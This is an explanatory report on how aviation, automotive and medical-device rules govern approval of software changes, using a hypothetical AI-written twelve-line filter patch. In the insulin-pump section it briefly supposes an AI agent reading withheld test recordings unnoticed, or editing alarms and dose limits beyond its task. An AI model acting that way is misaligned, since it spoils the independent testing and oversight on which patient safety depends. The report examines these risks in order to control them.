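The repair was quick because most airlines only had to reload the previous version, L103+, which was already approved and which they had used for years. They presumably lost the protection that L104 was meant to add. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, keeps the ban on L104 but also allows later versions that Airbus declares eligible, so a corrected version can enter service without a new directive.

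If Daniels is right, a reviewer who read only the changed lines of L104 could have found them correct, because the weakness was in how the code would behave on that hardware after a bit flipped. The same could be true of the twelve-line patch. Each of the filter's estimates depends on the previous one, so a flipped bit in the stored value would affect several later estimates. The impact analysis should cover this even though it isn't mentioned in any requirement about the filter's speed.

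### Learned models on aircraft

Replacing the filter with a neural network would create a different problem. The network's weights come from data, so nobody can trace each one to a requirement. SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE have been writing a standard for such components since 2019, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by their joint committee, describes the gap in existing standards, which assume that people design software for other people to understand and that its code traces to functions.

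The draft fills only part of the gap. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples before release and do not change afterwards, and only where the software level is C or lower. It excludes learning in service. The committee defends these limits as a cautious start with a new technology. It plans for a second issue to cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

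The schedule for ED-324 has slipped. A first ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

EASA has gone further than the FAA in drafting rules. It has applied its first two concept papers on AI to real projects through special conditions, which are requirements EASA writes for one product that the general rules do not cover. It published a third version for comment until August 2026. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* summarises the agency's first formal rule proposal, which covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. In a 2026 paper addressed to other authorities, EASA argues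 that the amount of evidence should depend on the safety risk and on how heavily people rely on the AI.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which is locked, from learning AI, which learns continuously. The agency plans to move step by step, starting where the risks are lower. It has no equivalent of EASA's proposed rules, but can address novel features through issue papers, which record how the agency and an applicant resolve a question on one project. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

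This machine-learning guidance is not aimed at the twelve-line patch because, although an AI wrote it, the patch is ordinary source code that people can read and trace to a requirement. A small neural network that did the same filtering in a level A computer would be outside the draft standard, however well it performed. A much larger network may still write level A code, because verifiers can examine the code without understanding the network that produced it.

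### Whether DO-178C bars code written by AI

DO-178C does not bar machine-written code. Its objectives concern the requirements, code, tests and records, and none requires a human to have written the code. Machine-written code needs the same evidence as code from an engineer. An applicant who wants to offer different evidence may propose another means of compliance. EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force “Abstraction Layer” Report #3* (2024) describes twenty criteria for judging alternative standards, with a trial on ISO 26262. The authorities would want the alternative to achieve the same aims, so it is unlikely to be an easy way to avoid the reviews.

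Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* that "vibe coding", in which people accept a language model's code with minimal review, offers no path to certification under DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262 because language models give no formal guarantee that their code is correct. Human programmers give no such guarantee either. The lack of review rules out vibe coding, and the researchers' remedy supports this reading. They built a system that puts a model's code through formal verification, a kind of mathematical proof, and sends it back for correction. They report that, for Java code, the system produces evidence relevant to the standards, which they call a step towards certification.

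A better objection to using a language model to write the code is that DO-178C considers how a team works as well as what it produces. Applicants submit plans and coding standards, and quality assurance checks that the developers followed them. A language model may answer the same request differently on another day, and its explanations of past decisions are less reliable than good design notes. This matters less at level A, where people independent of the author must check the code. At level C the standard allows authors to review their own code, which is hard to defend if the author is a model. Applicants would do well to require a human reviewer at that level, even though the standard does not demand independence.

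Independence is also weaker than it looks if one model writes the requirement, the code and the tests. A mistake about the filter's purpose can then appear in all three, leaving them consistent but wrong. A company could have a second model write the tests, but a model with similar training may make the same mistake. Whether either model must be qualified as a tool under DO-330, the companion standard for software tools, depends on which human checks the company wants to drop. The simplest arrangement for the patch is for one engineer to adopt the twelve lines and take responsibility for them as the developer, and for a second engineer who has not relied on the agent's explanation to verify them.

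## How manufacturers approve changes to vehicle software under ISO 26262

Manufacturers apply ISO 26262 to themselves, and nobody issues a licence under it. The standard therefore does not require a regulator to sign off changes to vehicle software, whereas a major change to flight control software needs a signature from the FAA, EASA or someone acting with their permission. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018), a company that claims compliance must meet each requirement, show that it does not apply, or justify a departure to an evaluator. Testing firms sell ISO 26262 certificates, which carmakers often want from suppliers, but a certificate is a commercial opinion and does not entitle anyone to sell a car.

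ISO 26262 sets fairly strict rules about who may check what within the company. Any permission required by law comes from outside the company and depends on the country.

### From request to decision

Change management under ISO 26262 has five steps. Someone submits a change request, identifying the baseline, describing the change exactly and giving the reason. Specialists then analyse the impact of the change. People with authority over the project, typically the project manager, the safety manager and someone from quality assurance, decide whether to accept, reject or postpone it. If they accept it, developers implement and verify the change by an agreed date. Finally, the company documents what changed, in which versions, and when it plans to deploy the result.

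The impact analysis resembles the one for aircraft software, but it must also identify which companies the change involves, because carmakers usually buy brake controllers from suppliers. Under ISO 26262, the carmaker and its suppliers are jointly responsible for compliance and agree on who does what in a development interface agreement. In the case of the twelve-line patch, a supplier's AI agent may never have seen the carmaker's requirements for the whole vehicle, and the carmaker may never see the supplier's source code. Unless the agreement makes someone responsible for considering both together, each company can competently analyze its own half and miss the same problem.

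ISO 26262 doesn't require a company to repeat all of its original safety work for every change. The company can tailor the work to the change, so the impact analysis also determines how much checking follows. If the company wrongly concludes from this analysis that a change doesn't affect stability control, it won't test stability control again.

### Degrees of independence

Besides ordinary reviews and tests, ISO 26262 requires confirmation measures, which are checks on the safety work itself. *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, from the Chinese automotive site 42HOW, distinguishes three kinds. A confirmation review compares an important document, such as the safety plan, with the standard. A functional safety audit examines whether the team followed its processes. A functional safety assessment judges whether the product is safe enough with respect to malfunctions. As 42HOW points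 out, the reviews and the audit don't consider whether the safety measures were a good choice, so the assessment has to judge that.

The standard grades the independence of the people who do this work:

- I0: the company should carry out the measure, and if it does, someone other than the author must do it.
- I1: the company must carry it out, using a different person.
- I2: that person must also come from another team, with a different direct superior.
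- I3: that person must come from another department or organisation, with separate management, resources and authority over releases.

The degree required depends on the measure and the ASIL.

| Confirmation measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis, and of the impact analysis for the whole system | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the safety case | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
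| Functional safety audit | None | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | None | I0 | I2 | I3 |

The first row is I3 throughout because the hazard analysis sets the ASIL. Otherwise, a team that underrated a hazard would also reduce the scrutiny of its own mistake, much as Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS allowed a design that depended on one sensor. The safety case is the company's written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe.

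I3 is stricter than independence under DO-178C, which requires a different person but not a different chain of command. The degrees of independence refer to superiors, departments and budgets, and an AI model has none of these. If the braking team runs one agent to write the patch and another to review it, both agents belong to the braking team, even if they use different models. Their work may be useful, but someone from outside the team still has to do the I3 review.

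### Release for production

The assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. The assessor can recommend conditional acceptance when some issues remain open but the system's safety is still evident. After a rejection, the company must correct the problems and have the product assessed again.

After a recommendation to release the software, a release manager with the authority to approve it must still sign a record of the version, its configuration, the supporting documents and the date. The standard calls this "release for production", a phrase that suits parts leaving a factory. But the release manager has much more power than the title suggests, because the same decision can release an over-the-air update, sent by mobile network or Wi-Fi, that changes the brakes of cars people already own, perhaps overnight.

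### The patch in an ASIL D brake controller

Job titles vary here too, and the supplier and carmaker may divide the work differently, but the patch needs roughly these signatures.

| Step | Who signs | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Submit the request | Engineer who adopts the agent's proposal | The baseline, the reason and the exact change |
| 2. Analyse the impact | Safety engineer | The list of affected functions, requirements and tests is complete |
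| 3. Confirm the analysis | Reviewer at I3 | The analysis meets the standard |
| 4. Decide | Project manager and safety manager | The change is worth making, and the plan is adequate |
| 5. Implement | Software developer | The code meets the revised requirement |
| 6. Verify | Reviewer and test engineer | The review and the tests support that claim |
| 7. Validate | Vehicle test engineer | A car with this software brakes safely on real roads |
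| 8. Update the safety case | Safety manager | The argument and its evidence describe the new version |
| 9. Audit and assess | Auditor and assessor at I3 | The team followed its process, and the system is safe enough |
| 10. Release | Carmaker's release manager | The company will send this version to cars |

The carmaker or its supplier employs everybody in the table, apart from any outside assessor they choose to hire.

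The safety engineer at step 2 has the hardest job, which is to find out whether the patch could make the controller wrongly detect a skid on a rippled road. Suppose the controller reads each wheel's speed 100 times a second. The old filter takes 110 milliseconds to register 90 per cent of a sudden change in speed, and the patched one takes 40. This is a useful gain, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels almost two metres in the time saved. But on a road with ripples half a metre apart, a car at 50 kilometres an hour hits about 28 of them a second. The old filter lets through about 14 per cent of that disturbance, and the patched one lets through about 42 per cent.

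The analysis has to cover every other function that uses the wheel speeds. Stability control compares them to detect a slide, cruise control uses them to hold a speed, and many cars detect a soft tyre from small differences between them.

ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong. If the filter meets its requirement but the requirement is bad for rippled roads, the safety team may leave the problem to the engineers who tune the brakes, who may assume that the safety team has dealt with it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from functions that work as designed but not well enough, though it is mainly for driver assistance and automated driving. The project manager should make one named person responsible for braking on rippled roads before accepting the change.

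This procedure does not exclude code written by AI. ISO 26262 recommends methods for each ASIL, and a company may substitute others if it explains why they satisfy the same requirement. A separate clause, on confidence in software tools, covers how far the company may rely on the agent's output without checking it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018) also calls for people's competence to match their responsibilities. The engineer at step 1 must therefore understand filters well enough to defend the patch without consulting the agent that wrote it.

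### What UN Regulation 156 adds

In Europe and other places that apply UN vehicle regulations, the law also requires an outside authority to audit how makers manage software updates. UN Regulation 156 has required makers to run a software update management system since 2021. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that the audit includes assessing the maker's system and interviewing its staff. The EU has applied the regulation to all new vehicle types since July 2024 and, since July 2026, also to new complete vehicles whose makers send updates after registration that affect type-approved characteristics.

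Under the 2021 text reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a manufacturer that passes assessment receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can check at any time that the manufacturer's system still complies, and can withdraw the certificate if it doesn't. For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it changes anything relevant to a type approval, and whether the manufacturer sought approval for it. The manufacturer must also confirm that the update has passed verification and validation.

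The regulation defines a software update to include changes to configuration parameters, so putting the patch in a calibration file would not exempt it from the rules. A controller that retunes itself on the road is harder to classify, because the definition describes a package that upgrades software to a new version, and self-adjustment involves no package. An authority would probably have to judge the adjustment rule and its bounds when approving the braking system.

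The manufacturer first decides whether an update affects a type-approved system, considering in particular whether old test results still cover the modified vehicle, so the authority does not examine every update. The old results probably do not cover a car with the brake patch, because the patch changes how the antilock function behaves and the UN braking rules for passenger cars include tests of that function. The manufacturer would then notify the authority that approved the brakes, which could accept that the car still complies or ask for a new test report.

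As with minor changes to aircraft, the party that wants to release the update, here the manufacturer, first judges whether to submit it to the authority. The written record offers some protection, since an authority that later audits the manufacturer can see which updates it chose not to submit. But the audit may come long after cars have installed those updates.

It can even be unclear which authority is responsible, because a manufacturer may get its certificate in one country and its type approval in another. According to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement in one such case in March 2026 and proposed that a single authority issue both. The UK replied that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that deal with several authorities, and suggested better exchange of information instead. Germany, the UK, France, Luxembourg and the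 Netherlands made a further joint proposal in May.

The rules on identifying software are changing too. The United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l’ONU N° 156* (2026) made one set of amendments binding from 4 June 2026. A working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets the "01 series" of amendments as requiring an identification number for every type approval that a manufacturer assesses when it updates registered cars, unless it plans no updates for that system. Another 2026 proposal would add software identification to the braking regulations. An investigator could then use the number to tell which approved version a car was running.

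### The United States and China

In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles. The federal braking standard sets requirements for how well a car stops but does not prescribe how companies write or change software. A maker could release the twelve-line patch without asking the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for approval.

NHTSA's main power applies after the maker releases the software. A maker that determines its cars have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars free of charge. If the slow filter were a safety defect, the patch would be the recall remedy. NHTSA could challenge an inadequate remedy, but it would not approve the code before release.

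China exercises more control in advance. According to the law firm CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice in February 2025 on product admission, recalls and over-the-air updates for connected cars with combined driver assistance. Digital Policy Alert's *MIIT notice on strengthening the management of intelligent networked vehicle product access* lists the notice as in force since 28 February 2025. Under the official guide annexed to it, gov.cn's *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, makers are to designate a department and an individual responsible for safety.

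Chinese manufacturers generally file an update with the ministry before releasing it. Updates related to autonomous driving need the regulator's approval, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *China mandates regulatory approval for EV over-the-air updates*. Draft rules from the market regulator would forbid updates without prior filing, according to Ge (2025), *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. A mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates has applied since 1 January 2026, according to *Smart Car OTA Industry Report, 2025-2026*.

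The brake patch would need at least a filing. If it corrected a defect, it would also count as a recall, according to the engineering company APA Engineering. Through a filing, the government learns about the update before drivers receive it, but an official has not necessarily tested the brakes. NHTSA cannot count on such advance notice.

### Learned components and the next edition

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles. A publicly available specification (PAS) needs less agreement than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 deals mainly with machine learning and supplements ISO 26262, whose methods suit written code better than learned weights.

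Its main addition after deployment is a duty to keep checking whether the original safety argument still holds. A learned component can fail without any fault in its code, for instance because the roads contain something that its training data did not. Before release, the maker should plan how to monitor the component in the field and how to assess and correct the risks this monitoring reveals. If the maker corrects a risk by retraining the model, it has to renew the evidence for the retrained model before deploying it.

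ISO/PAS 8800 would apply if a neural network replaced the wheel-speed filter, but it does not cover the twelve-line patch, which puts no AI in the car. It also gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, so a carmaker that wants a rule for its coding agent must use ISO 26262. The current edition of that standard dates from 2018, before such agents existed, and in November 2024 ISO confirmed Part 6, on software development, unchanged. A third edition is in preparation. Until then, companies must work out for themselves how the 2018 text applies to code from an AI agent.

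### A camera repair that disabled the brakes

Supporters of self-approval argue that it is faster and better informed. The maker and its supplier have the source code, the test tracks and the data from cars in use, and an authority would have to learn most of what it needed to know from them. People can also die while waiting for an update that repairs something dangerous. The FDA took 176 days to clear Insulet's change to its insulin pump, and a similar delay for a brake update could leave drivers with faulty brakes for nearly six months.

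One objection to manufacturer approval is that the company deciding whether to release an update also pays for any delay. Holding a finished update for another month of testing costs money immediately. A crash may never happen, and if it does, other people bear much of the harm. Expensive recalls and lawsuits also give the manufacturer reasons to be careful, but those costs are uncertain and may come after the release manager has changed jobs.

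In 2025, Volvo recalled some plug-in hybrid and electric cars that could lose their brakes completely when going downhill. NHTSA traced the defect to an over-the-air update that Volvo had sent out to fix rear-view cameras that failed in reverse. If the driver used a mode in which lifting off the accelerator slows the car, and then coasted for about a minute and 40 seconds without touching a pedal, pressing the brake pedal might do nothing.

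In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), Volvo attributes the brake failures to a faulty modification of the brake control software, which Continental supplied. The defect affected 11,469 cars, and drivers got no warning before the brakes failed. Volvo knew of three related accidents, none of which caused injuries.

Volvo received the first report on 13 May 2025, and its engineers reproduced the fault on 11 June. They classed it as critical that day and decided to inform the authorities. Volvo warned owners on 12 June and launched a recall on 16 June to fix the fault with new software. By 15 July, about 1,000 cars still lacked the repair, and NHTSA publicly urged their owners to install it.

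The speed of the repair supports letting manufacturers approve their own software changes. Volvo launched the recall five days after reproducing the fault, and about nine in ten of the cars had the new software a month later. But the 29 days before Volvo reproduced the fault show the weakness of having the regulator act afterwards. People were driving cars that might not stop, and NHTSA depended on Volvo to find out why.

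An outside authority might not have prevented the defect. Volvo also sells cars in Europe, so an authority there had presumably audited its update system under Regulation 156. That audit checks whether a company has a process for detecting effects on other systems, but a company with such a process can still overlook an effect. The regulation also requires that a car can restore its old software after a failed update, but this would not have helped because the update installed correctly. An official who read the change might have failed to think of coasting for 100 seconds, as Volvo's engineers had.

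Independent assessment within the company looks like a better remedy for the conflict of interest than sending every update to an authority, provided that the I3 assessor can stop a release. ISO 26262 leaves some doubt about this, because the assessor only makes a recommendation to the release manager, who decides. A carmaker could remove the doubt with a rule that nobody may release ASIL D software that the assessor has rejected.

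An assessor who approves the twelve-line patch should also examine everything else in the package that will reach the car, including any changes the supplier has made since the last release for reasons unrelated to the filter. People who thought of the Volvo update as a camera repair, for example, had little reason to test the car on a long descent.

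## How the FDA approves device changes in advance

An insulin pump maker has less freedom than a US carmaker, because the FDA must clear some changes before they ship. Since 2022, however, a federal statute has explicitly let the FDA authorise a change before anyone has made it.

### Which changes need a new application

If a device reached the market through a 510(k), its maker must submit a new one for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in the intended use. The rule is broader for devices with premarket approval, whose makers must submit a supplement to the original application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. The maker documents all other changes in its quality system, the procedures and records it uses to control design and production.

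As with aircraft and cars, the company first decides for itself whether a change needs the regulator's review. The word "could" limits its discretion, because a company that expects no harm must still apply if a significant effect is possible. The rule also covers improvements. The twelve-line patch alters when and how much insulin a pump gives, so it would almost certainly need a new 510(k).

If each review took 176 days, as Insulet's clearance did, a company that retrained a model every three months would have the next version ready before the FDA had decided on the previous one.

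### A plan authorised with the device

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists future changes and explains how the maker will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application.

In 2019, the FDA proposed approving device changes in advance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans for such changes to 2020. Congress expressly provided for these plans in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new 510(k) or supplement. The FDA can require the maker to meet performance requirements and to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. In the FDA's webinar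 for manufacturers, *Final Guidance* (2025), an agency official said that section 515C applies to every type of device, with or without AI, and that plans are optional.

The FDA's detailed guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The 2024 version took its definitions of AI from an executive order that President Trump revoked seven weeks later, which gave the FDA at least one reason to revise it. The 2025 version keeps the three-part plan and the same routes to authorisation. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a decision flowchart and example scenarios in the 2025 version, both of which were also in the 2024 version. Neither version is binding, but a company that doesn't follow the guidance has to persuade the FDA's reviewers that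 its alternative satisfies the law.

The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each change, the reason for it and how often the maker expects to make it. Under the 2024 guidance, a plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. Suitable changes include retraining a model to perform better, accepting data from another make of sensor, and improving results for a particular group of patients. Changes must stay within the device's intended use, and generally within the conditions and patients for which the FDA authorised it.

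The second part, the modification protocol, covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their acceptance criteria, and the procedure for updating devices. The maker must keep the test data away from whoever develops the change. The maker should compare each new version with both the original and the version it replaces, because small losses can add up over repeated updates. If the software drives hardware, the maker must also test the effect on the hardware.

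The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the combined effect of all of them. The number of possible combinations is a good reason to keep the list short. Three optional changes can produce eight versions of a device, and ten can produce 1,024.

Under a plan, the maker produces the same evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps it in its own records. The agency has seen the tests and the pass marks but not the results. It also does not intend to review those changes again if the maker later applies for something else. The FDA therefore approves the method of making a change rather than the finished change, and the maker judges whether each version has passed.

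For this reason, the agency cares how well the company follows its own procedures. It must refuse a plan for a device that needs premarket approval if the company's manufacturing methods or controls don't meet the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it can withhold clearance only if the failure to comply is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, wonders whether the FDA will also reject plans from companies with a poor record of controlling design changes. That would be sensible, because the plan relies on those controls.

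Section 515C also stops companies from relying on unreviewed changes to an existing device when they seek clearance for a new one. To show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, a company must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version the maker has since changed under a plan. The changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

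### Automatic and local changes

The plan must specify whether each change is manual or automatic, and whether it is global or local. A manual change requires a person to act, review or decide before it takes effect, while software makes an automatic change without that step. A global change is the same on every device, while a local one depends on the hospital or the patient.

| | Global | Local |
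|---|---|---|
| Manual | The maker sends one new filter to every pump | The maker retrains ventilator software for patients at particular hospitals |
| Automatic | A server retrains a model overnight and updates every pump | Each pump retrains a model on its own wearer's data |

When changes are automatic, nobody approves the individual versions. The last human decisions are the maker's approval of the plan and the FDA's authorisation of it. Under its 2024 guidance, the FDA will consider plans for automatic changes, though it warns that they add complexity. It suggests that makers set clear boundaries on what an update can do, and recommends that they discuss such plans with the agency before applying.

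It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised such a plan. In December 2024, the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices then on the market were locked. That may be too sweeping, since the FDA had cleared the adaptive iLet pump the year before. But the iLet needs no plan, because the FDA reviewed its adaptation as part of the device, so adjusting to its wearer does not legally count as a modification.

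A company that wants its pump to adapt automatically can either build an adaptation rule into the device and test it in a trial, as Beta Bionics did, or sell a locked device with a plan for automatic updates. The first route has a clear precedent and gives the FDA clinical results from the adapting device before anyone buys it.

### When a change fails its tests

The protocol should state that if a change has an "unresolvable failure", such as failing to meet an acceptance criterion, the maker will record the failure and not implement the change. Failures that have nothing to do with the plan are an exception. For example, if a laboratory tested a new filter with a broken sensor, the maker can replace the sensor and repeat the test.

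The exception is reasonable, but the company investigating the failure also wants the update to pass. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If the company finds reasons to run five independent tests, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 23 per cent. A plan should therefore limit the number of repeats and require someone outside the project to agree on the cause of the failure before each repeat.

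A maker can also depart from the plan without failing a test. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allows the maker to retrain it for certain patients, but the maker has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The maker still needs a new application because it did not follow the agreed method.

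Another example is a hospital monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable. After retraining, it can also predict instability. The maker cannot advertise the new ability under the plan, because the plan contains no tests for predictions.

Shipping a significant change outside the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute. The FDA could then seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

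### A model plan for the insulin pump

The plan below would let a maker adjust the glucose filter in a pump. Its numbers are only illustrative, and a real plan would be far longer and would justify each one.

| Part | Item | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Change | Set a to any value from 0.2 to 0.4. All other code, the sensor types, the glucose target and the dose limits stay the same. |
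| | Reason | Cut insulin delivery sooner when glucose falls. |
| | Type and frequency | Manual and global, at most twice a year. |
| Modification protocol | Data | Use recordings that represent all the people for whom the FDA cleared the pump. A separate team withholds the test recordings from the people and software that choose the new value. |
| | Tests | Compare the new version with the original and the current one, in simulation and on real pumps. |
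| | First criterion | The filter registers 90 per cent of a sudden fall at least 10 minutes sooner than the original. |
| | Second criterion | One reading that is 100 mg/dL too high does not take a simulated wearer from 110 to below 70. |
| | Third criterion | Time below 70 mg/dL rises by no more than 0.2 percentage points over the original. |
| | Failure | Record it and do not release the version. An independent reviewer must agree on the cause before any repeat. |
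| | Update | A named release manager signs. Wearers receive a notice and new instructions. |
| | Monitoring | Review reports of severe low glucose every week for three months. Restore the previous version if they exceed a rate fixed beforehand. |
| Impact assessment | Benefit | Wearers spend less time with low glucose. |
| | Risks | The pump may respond to stray high readings. A noisier estimate may also trigger false alarms and make the motor change speed more often. |

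The second criterion sets the upper limit of 0.4. Suppose a wearer's glucose is steady at 110 and the sensor wrongly reports 210. The filter's estimate rises by a × 100. If the pump gives enough insulin to cancel that rise, and does not cut later delivery in time to compensate, the wearer's real glucose eventually falls by the same amount. It falls to 90 with a = 0.2, to 70 (a common threshold for low glucose) with a = 0.4, and to 60 with a = 0.5.

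The twelve-line patch does not fit this plan because it sets a to 0.5, which is above the limit, and changes the surrounding code, which the plan excludes. The maker could submit a new 510(k) for the patch or ask the FDA to authorise a wider plan. Changing a plan generally requires a new application too, though a special 510(k), a simpler application for changes to a company's own device, may be enough if well-established tests exist.

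The maker could also discard the patch and set a to 0.4 under the existing plan, if that value passed the tests. The filter would take 25 minutes to register 90 per cent of a sudden fall, compared with 55 for the original and 20 for the patch. The maker would get most of the patch's improvement without a new application. The AI agent would still have helped by finding the delay.

However, the agent found the delay by studying field data, and if the maker tests the new value on the same data, the results may look better than they should. Keeping test data from engineers is fairly easy, but an agent with access to all the maker's files may read the test recordings without anyone noticing. The maker therefore has to block the agent's access to the recordings before it starts work.

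The AI guidance does not strictly apply to this pump, because an ordinary filter contains no AI model. Section 515C does apply, but the guidance for devices in general is less settled. The FDA released that guidance, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), as a draft in August 2024. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its "A-list" of higher-priority guidances for the year ending September 2026. It was still a draft in April 2026, according to *FDA PCCP Guide for AI/ML Medical Devices* (Chen, 2026).

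### Whether a plan could cover any code an AI writes

A company might want a much broader plan that lets its AI agent change any part of the pump's software as long as the new version passes a fixed set of tests. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) compares a PCCP to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code, except that the FDA approves the tests first. If the tests are good enough, what the code looks like and who wrote it may seem unimportant.

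The FDA already accepts plans for retraining a model that specify which parts of the model may change, the data, the method and the results the new version must achieve. These plans don't list the new value of every weight, because nobody knows those values in advance. A plan for AI-written code could arguably specify the same things without listing the exact code.

But retraining is a limited kind of change. In its guidance, the FDA asks the maker to identify which parts of the software will change and to justify any change in the model's structure. A retrained glucose model still receives glucose readings and produces an estimate, whereas an agent with permission to edit everything could change the alarms, the dose limits or the code that detects a blocked tube. No fixed set of tests covers every such change, and the maker could not assess the risks of changes it had not imagined. The open-ended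 plan therefore does not meet the guidance, which calls for a limited number of specific changes.

The FDA might accept a narrower plan that lets an agent replace the filter's code with any code that takes the same input, produces the same kind of output and stays within fixed limits on delay, noise, memory and running time. Engineers can check all of these thoroughly for a dozen lines, perhaps with a mathematical proof. The twelve-line patch could then qualify even if nobody had described its lines in advance, as long as it also passed the test with a stray reading. The FDA has not endorsed such a plan, and a company would have to propose one to find out whether it would. This approach would be much harder to apply to the whole dosing algorithm, because nobody has written down everything the algorithm must do correctly for every wearer.

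### How many makers use plans

Few makers of AI devices have adopted plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, published in JAMA Health Forum in May. Of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4 per cent) had a plan. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and conclude that there are unidentified barriers to using plans.

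Plans may deter some makers because they cost money before they save any. The maker has to predict its changes, design tests for them and defend both to the FDA while it is trying to get its first version on sale. Some makers may also not intend to change their devices significantly.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, counts 170 devices with plans. This number is much higher mainly because it includes devices of all kinds, with or without AI, and runs to April 2026. Dividing it by the number of AI devices would therefore not give an adoption rate. Within radiology, the preprint counts 37 devices with plans, 34 of which use AI. The FDA cleared 22 of those 34 in 2025, so use is growing from a low base.

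The counts also depend on which records the researchers trust. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's public database did not match the device's own summary, and the researchers had to resolve the mismatch by hand. Chen cites an earlier count of 26 AI devices with plans up to May 2025. All 26 were in class II, and none had come through premarket approval. Insulin-dosing software is also in class II, so a plan for a pump would not be the first in its class, though it would probably carry more risk than a plan for software that helps a radiologist.

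The public often cannot tell what the FDA agreed to. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users, and found all four for 72 per cent of the plans. Of the plans with a way of notifying users, 70 per cent used a change to the labelling or instructions, and only 30 per cent involved writing to users directly. Someone who has worn a pump for two years is unlikely to reread the manual, so a manufacturer that makes its pump respond faster should tell wearers directly.

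The radiology preprint also found that public summaries described no continuous performance monitoring and gave no threshold for retraining when performance declines. The full plans may contain both, because companies can keep confidential details out of the summaries. But a hospital that relies on the summary cannot tell how far performance must fall before the maker acts. The researchers want the FDA to require standard reporting of these controls as a condition of authorising a plan.

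### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Devices built on generative AI, such as large language models, are harder to fit into a plan because they accept open-ended questions and can answer the same question in different ways. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a paper on these devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither a draft rule nor guidance, and it does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

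The paper grades risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. According to Innolitics, the FDA's examples place advice on adjusting background insulin high on this scale, even though the software only gives information. A pump that acted by itself on a language model's output would presumably rank higher.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes three ways these devices can change. The maker may update or retrain the software, the model may keep changing during use, or an outside company that supplies the model may alter it. The FDA is considering responses that range from documenting the change in the maker's quality system to requiring authorisation before it takes effect. One option, for changes the maker can anticipate, is a predetermined change control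 plan (PCCP).

The third kind of change does not fit well with sign-off, because a supplier can alter the device without any decision by its maker. The FDA asks how makers should detect such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to receive notice of changes. A maker of a safety-critical device should probably insist on the fixed version, since from a notice it learns only that its evidence is out of date.

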